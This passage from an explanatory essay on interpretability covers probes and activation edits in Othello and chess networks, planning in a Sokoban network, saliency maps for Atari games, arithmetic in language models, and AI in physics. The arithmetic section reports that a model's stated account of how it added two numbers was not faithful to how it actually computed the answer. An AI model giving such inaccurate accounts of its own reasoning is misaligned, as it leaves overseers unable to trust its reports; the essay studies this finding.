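| Change a disc's colour (Li and colleagues) | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| The same, giving a board that no legal game can reach | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Change a disc's colour by adding one direction (Nanda and colleagues) | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Remove a disc by adding one direction (Nanda and colleagues) | 2.73 | 0.02 |

An average of 0.12 errors is about one wrong move for every 8 edited boards. The second row is the most impressive, because those boards can't have appeared in the network's training data. The edits change the network's moves, nearly always to the ones that are legal on the edited board. In the case study of pins in chess, shifting the activations changed the chess network's evaluations but rarely its move.

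The result holds across several networks. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) tested seven language models on Othello and found that they learned very similar features of the board. *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (Karvonen, 2024) extended the work to chess, with networks trained on 16 million human games from Lichess to predict the written record of a game one character at a time. The larger network made legal moves 99.8% of the time and won 64% of its games against the weakest level of Stockfish, which has an Elo rating of roughly 1300.

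A linear probe identified the contents of each square with 99.6% accuracy in this network and 74.7% in an untrained one. Karvonen then deleted a piece that the network was about to move from the network's internal representation of the board. With the edit, 92.0% of the network's moves were legal on the altered board, up from 40.5% without it. The edit also blurred the network's representation of other pieces, which may be why the figure stayed well below 100%.

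The chess network also estimates how strong the players are, which helps it predict their moves. Karvonen calculated a direction for skill by subtracting the average activations in weak players' games from those in strong players' games. When games began with 20 random moves, the network beat Stockfish's weakest level only 16.7% of the time. Adding the skill direction to the network's activations raised its win rate to 43.2%. Karvonen suggests that the random moves had led the network to predict the moves of weak players. Anyone who judged the network only by those games would have underestimated it, just as anyone who looked only at Leela's final moves would miss the solutions that its earlier layers had found to the forgotten puzzles.

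### One model of the game or many local rules?

These experiments show that Othello-GPT uses an internal board, but not how it computes one. The network can't replay a game of up to 60 moves one move at a time, as a person would, because it has only eight layers and can't feed a finished board back into its early layers.

OthelloGPT seems to rely partly on a large number of local rules. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes a neuron that other researchers found in 2024. If a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, the neuron marks B4, C4 and D4 as belonging to that player. This is often right, because the new disc may have trapped the discs next to it. But the rule ignores the colours of the discs on B4 and C4, so it is sometimes wrong and other neurons have to correct it. It also covers only one line of squares,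 whereas a programmer would write one rule that applied to every line on the board.

Singh and colleagues searched for such neurons automatically. For each neuron, they fitted a *decision tree*, a series of yes-or-no questions, to predict the neuron's activation from the contents of the squares, the latest move and the discs that move had turned over. Short rules of this kind described roughly half the neurons in one of the later layers. When they ablated the neurons for a particular pattern of discs, the network got much worse at predicting moves that depended on that pattern, while its predictions of other moves worsened much less.

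Critics object that a collection of local rules is not a model of the game. Rules that are only usually right should fail in unusual cases, and Othello-GPT does fail occasionally. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) had it generate 1,000 games, picking each move at random according to the network's probabilities. It made at least one illegal move in 115 of the games. Illegal moves were rare, at roughly one in 500, but a program that followed the exact rules would never make one.

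Nanda and colleagues found another sign that the network has more than one method. In the second half of the game, it often identified the legal moves at a layer before its internal board was complete. With few squares left to fill, simpler clues may be enough. But editing the internal board in these positions changed the predicted moves, reducing the average number of errors from 1.99 to 0.11, so the network must also have been using the board.

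The network's representation of the board may be more orderly than the rules that produce it. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2026) introduced a probe that treats the square and the disc's owner as separate ingredients and combines them in the same way across the board. Cao and colleagues compared this probe with a standard set of linear probes. The new probe was 99.2% accurate and the standard set 99.4%, but the new probe had little more than half as many parameters. This is evidence against the view that the network represents the board as 64 unrelated facts, though it doesn't prove that the network uses the shared structure. Local rules are therefore compatible with a single board, because the rules could fill it in piece by piece and later layers could use it as a whole.

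The objection is much stronger for a second version of Othello-GPT, which Li and colleagues trained on the far smaller number of available championship games. Its first choice was illegal 5.17% of the time. Cao and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Vafa and colleagues, in which this version predicted a move after one sequence of moves but not after another that led to the same board. When Vafa and colleagues replaced even a small fraction of its moves with other legal ones, most of the games it produced were invalid. Karvonen suspected that the championship version was trained on too few games, and the success of the chess networks, which were trained on about 120 times as many, supports this.

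Researchers know less about how chess-playing language models calculate the board position. In *Understanding How Chess-Playing Language Models Compute Linear Board Representations*, Mei notes that earlier work had not explained this calculation and proposes an algorithm for it.

### Plans in Sokoban

Sokoban is a puzzle where a worker pushes boxes onto target squares in a grid with walls. The worker can't pull a box, so one push into a corner can make the level unsolvable. The rules are as exact as those of chess, but players have no agreed vocabulary for the parts of a plan, so researchers had to define their own.

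Most of this research concerns the DRC, a type of network that DeepMind introduced in 2019. It learns by trial and error, without an explicit search. Unlike Leela's network, it is *recurrent*, meaning that it runs the same layers several times before each move and carries activations over to the next move. It solves more levels if it gets extra time before its first move, which is behavioural evidence of planning. Researchers can't give Leela's network extra time in this way, because it runs through its 15 layers only once.

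*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) reports that the network often moves the worker back and forth in difficult positions. These moves achieve nothing on the board, but each one gives the network another round of computation, so a commentator would not find the reason for them in the position.

Bush and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained linear probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the worker will next step onto it and the direction in which the worker will next push a box off it. Each probe used the activations of only one square. Together, the predictions form a map of the route the worker and boxes will take. The map improves while the network runs, before the worker has moved.

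Bush and colleagues tested whether the network follows this map by using levels with a short route and a long one. They changed the activations so that the map showed the long route, and the worker usually took it. This is strong evidence that the network follows the map, because random damage to the activations might have made the worker blunder but would be very unlikely to send it along that particular route. The method also worked on a single-layer DRC.

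Taufeeque and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, went on to explain how the network builds the plan. Some of its channels, which hold one number for each square, each stand for a direction. A high number on a square in the "right" channel means that a box on that square will go right. The network's weights then extend the plan in both directions, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. In this simplified example, B is a box, T is its target and > is a high number in the "right" channel:

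```
Start     B  .  .  .  T
Round 1   >  .  .  >  T
Round 2   >  >  >  >  T
```

In round 1, the plan starts at both ends. In round 2, it grows by one square from each end, and the two parts meet. If a wall blocks the route, the network puts negative numbers there. These numbers spread back along the path and cancel its last few steps, which lets another route grow instead.

This explanation is at Marr's algorithmic level, and it goes further than anything researchers have found about Leela's look-ahead. It helps that Sokoban has no opponent, so a plan needs only one route for each box, whereas a chess plan needs an answer to every good reply. The network is also much smaller, with about 1.3 million parameters to Leela's 109 million.

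Taufeeque and colleagues say they have "substantially" reverse-engineered the plan and how the network constructs it, which is less than a full account of the network. One way to measure what is missing would be to write the algorithm they describe as an ordinary program and see whether it fails on the same game levels as the network.

### Saliency maps for Atari games

In the late 2010s, researchers often used *saliency maps* to explain networks that played Atari video games. A saliency map highlights the parts of the screen that most affect the network's output. One way to make a map is to blur a small patch of the screen, record how much the output changes, and repeat this for every patch. Suppose a network gives "move left" a probability of 70%. If blurring the ball lowers this to 40% and blurring the score lowers it to 65%, the ball will be bright on the map and the score will be dim.

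In the game Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. A good tactic is to dig a tunnel through the wall so that the ball bounces around behind it. If a saliency map highlights the bricks next to a tunnel, this shows only that those pixels affect the network's output. They would do so whether the network had learned to aim for the tunnel or had learned a fixed response to that arrangement of bricks.

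Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, reviewed how researchers used saliency maps and found that many of the explanations were subjective and that no result could have refuted them. They proposed turning each explanation into a prediction and testing it by altering the game. For example, if the network aims for tunnels, moving the tunnel should move the bright patch with it. They tested explanations from three types of saliency map this way, and the explanations often failed. They concluded that saliency maps are useful for finding ideas to test but don't explain a network's behaviour.

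Video games lack two of the advantages of chess. They have no standard engine to identify the best joystick movement and no agreed vocabulary for what a good player does. The third advantage is weaker. The game's code fixes the rules exactly, but the network takes pixels as input, and a researcher who wants to move a tunnel has to change the state of a running program, which is much harder than adding a pawn to a chess position.

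Saliency maps are now mostly of historical interest as explanations of game-playing networks. Later researchers have turned to the networks' internal states, as in the Sokoban studies. Li and colleagues put the idea behind the maps to better use by changing one square at a time on Othello-GPT's internal board, rather than blurring part of the input, and measuring the effect on the network's top-rated move. For the version trained on random games, the squares that mattered most were almost always the ones that made the move legal. For the championship version, many other squares mattered too, as we would expect if it had also learned some strategy. Anyone can check the first result against the rules of Othello, but there is no similar check for a saliency map of a Breakout screen.

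### Arithmetic in language models

Most of what large language models write about has no exact rules, no reference engine and no agreed list of concepts. Arithmetic is an exception, because its rules are exact, a calculator always gives the right answer, and schoolchildren learn names for the steps.

Even so, language models add differently from schoolchildren. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin et al., 2024) traced most of the models' accuracy on simple sums to a collection of neurons that each apply a rule of thumb. Some respond to numbers in a certain range, others to a pattern of digits. One neuron, for example, raises the scores of the answers "5", "05" and "005". More of these neurons raise the score of the right answer than of any other answer, although no single neuron works out the sum.

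Researchers at Anthropic reported in 2025 that their model Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 along two paths at once. One path estimated that the answer was about 92, and the other worked out that it must end in 5. Together these gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, its reply described the method taught in schools, adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1. In Jacovi and Goldberg's terms, this explanation was plausible, since the school method does give 95, but it was not faithful to how the model had computed the answer.

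The small networks that Zhong and colleagues trained to add on a dial used much tidier methods, which a single formula could describe. Those networks learned only that task, whereas a language model learns arithmetic along with everything else, from text that contains some sums far more often than others. A large model therefore may not use the algorithm that researchers find in a small network trained on a similar task.

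### Right answers that do not reach the output

Leela's forgotten puzzles lead Sandmann and colleagues to think that other models may also have abilities that their outputs don't reveal. Their evidence comes only from chess networks, but researchers have found a similar effect in language models. In *Overthinking the Truth* (2023), Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt gave language models a few solved examples, which in some tests had wrong answers, followed by a new question. Predictions read from the early layers were about equally accurate with right and wrong examples, but after a certain layer, accuracy with the wrong examples began to fall. Some attention heads in the late layers copied the wrong answers, and removing these heads reduced the effect.

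As in Leela, the language model's late layers replace a better answer with a worse one. But it is less clear that the language model has made a mistake, because it is trained to predict how a text continues, and a list of wrong answers may well continue with another one. Sandmann and colleagues could check whether Leela had made a mistake by running the search that the network learns from. Researchers have no such search for most questions that people ask a language model.

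The logit lens also works less well on language models. Leela uses the activations of all 64 squares to choose one move, and the lens can read them all at once. In a language model, the lens reads one word or part of a word at a time. This is enough for a question with a one-word answer, but the activations might contain a paragraph-long argument that doesn't show up in the next word.

### Solutions in physics that nobody understands

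Mario Krenn, a University of Tübingen researcher who works on AI for physics, expects computers to produce solutions physicists can't understand, probably soon. According to *Media Monitor*, he told MIT Technology Review that this would be unacceptable because the point of physics is to understand everything from first principles. He calls it the "dystopia of future science". Malone (2026) raises the same possibility in *AI's black box problem*.

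AI models can already solve many research problems in physics. *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (Kagan-Kans, 2026) describes a test created by Suvrat Raju, a theoretical physicist in Bengaluru, and his colleagues. They asked other physicists for small, unpublished results that would each take a leading researcher about a day. By September 2026, the best models could solve about 60% of the problems. When the full set was ready, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved nearly 90%.

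These problems resemble chess puzzles, because someone already knows the solution and can compare it with the model's. Krenn worries about problems that no person has solved. For those problems, physics may lack all three advantages of chess. The exact rules may be what physicists are trying to discover. An experiment can test a prediction, but it can't rate each step of the reasoning that led to it. And if the solution depends on a new idea, nobody will have a name for that idea.

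A physicist could confirm by experiment that a formula works and still not know why. The closest parallel in chess is the endgame table in Toronto, where masters learned no ideas from the table's perfect moves.

Krenn thinks that new tools, perhaps themselves based on AI, could break such solutions into manageable pieces. The masters who tried to divide up the 71-move endgame win by hand could not agree on its phases. Physicists would have an advantage over them if a piece of one solution also solved a different problem, because that would show the piece was more than a convenient way of dividing up the first solution.
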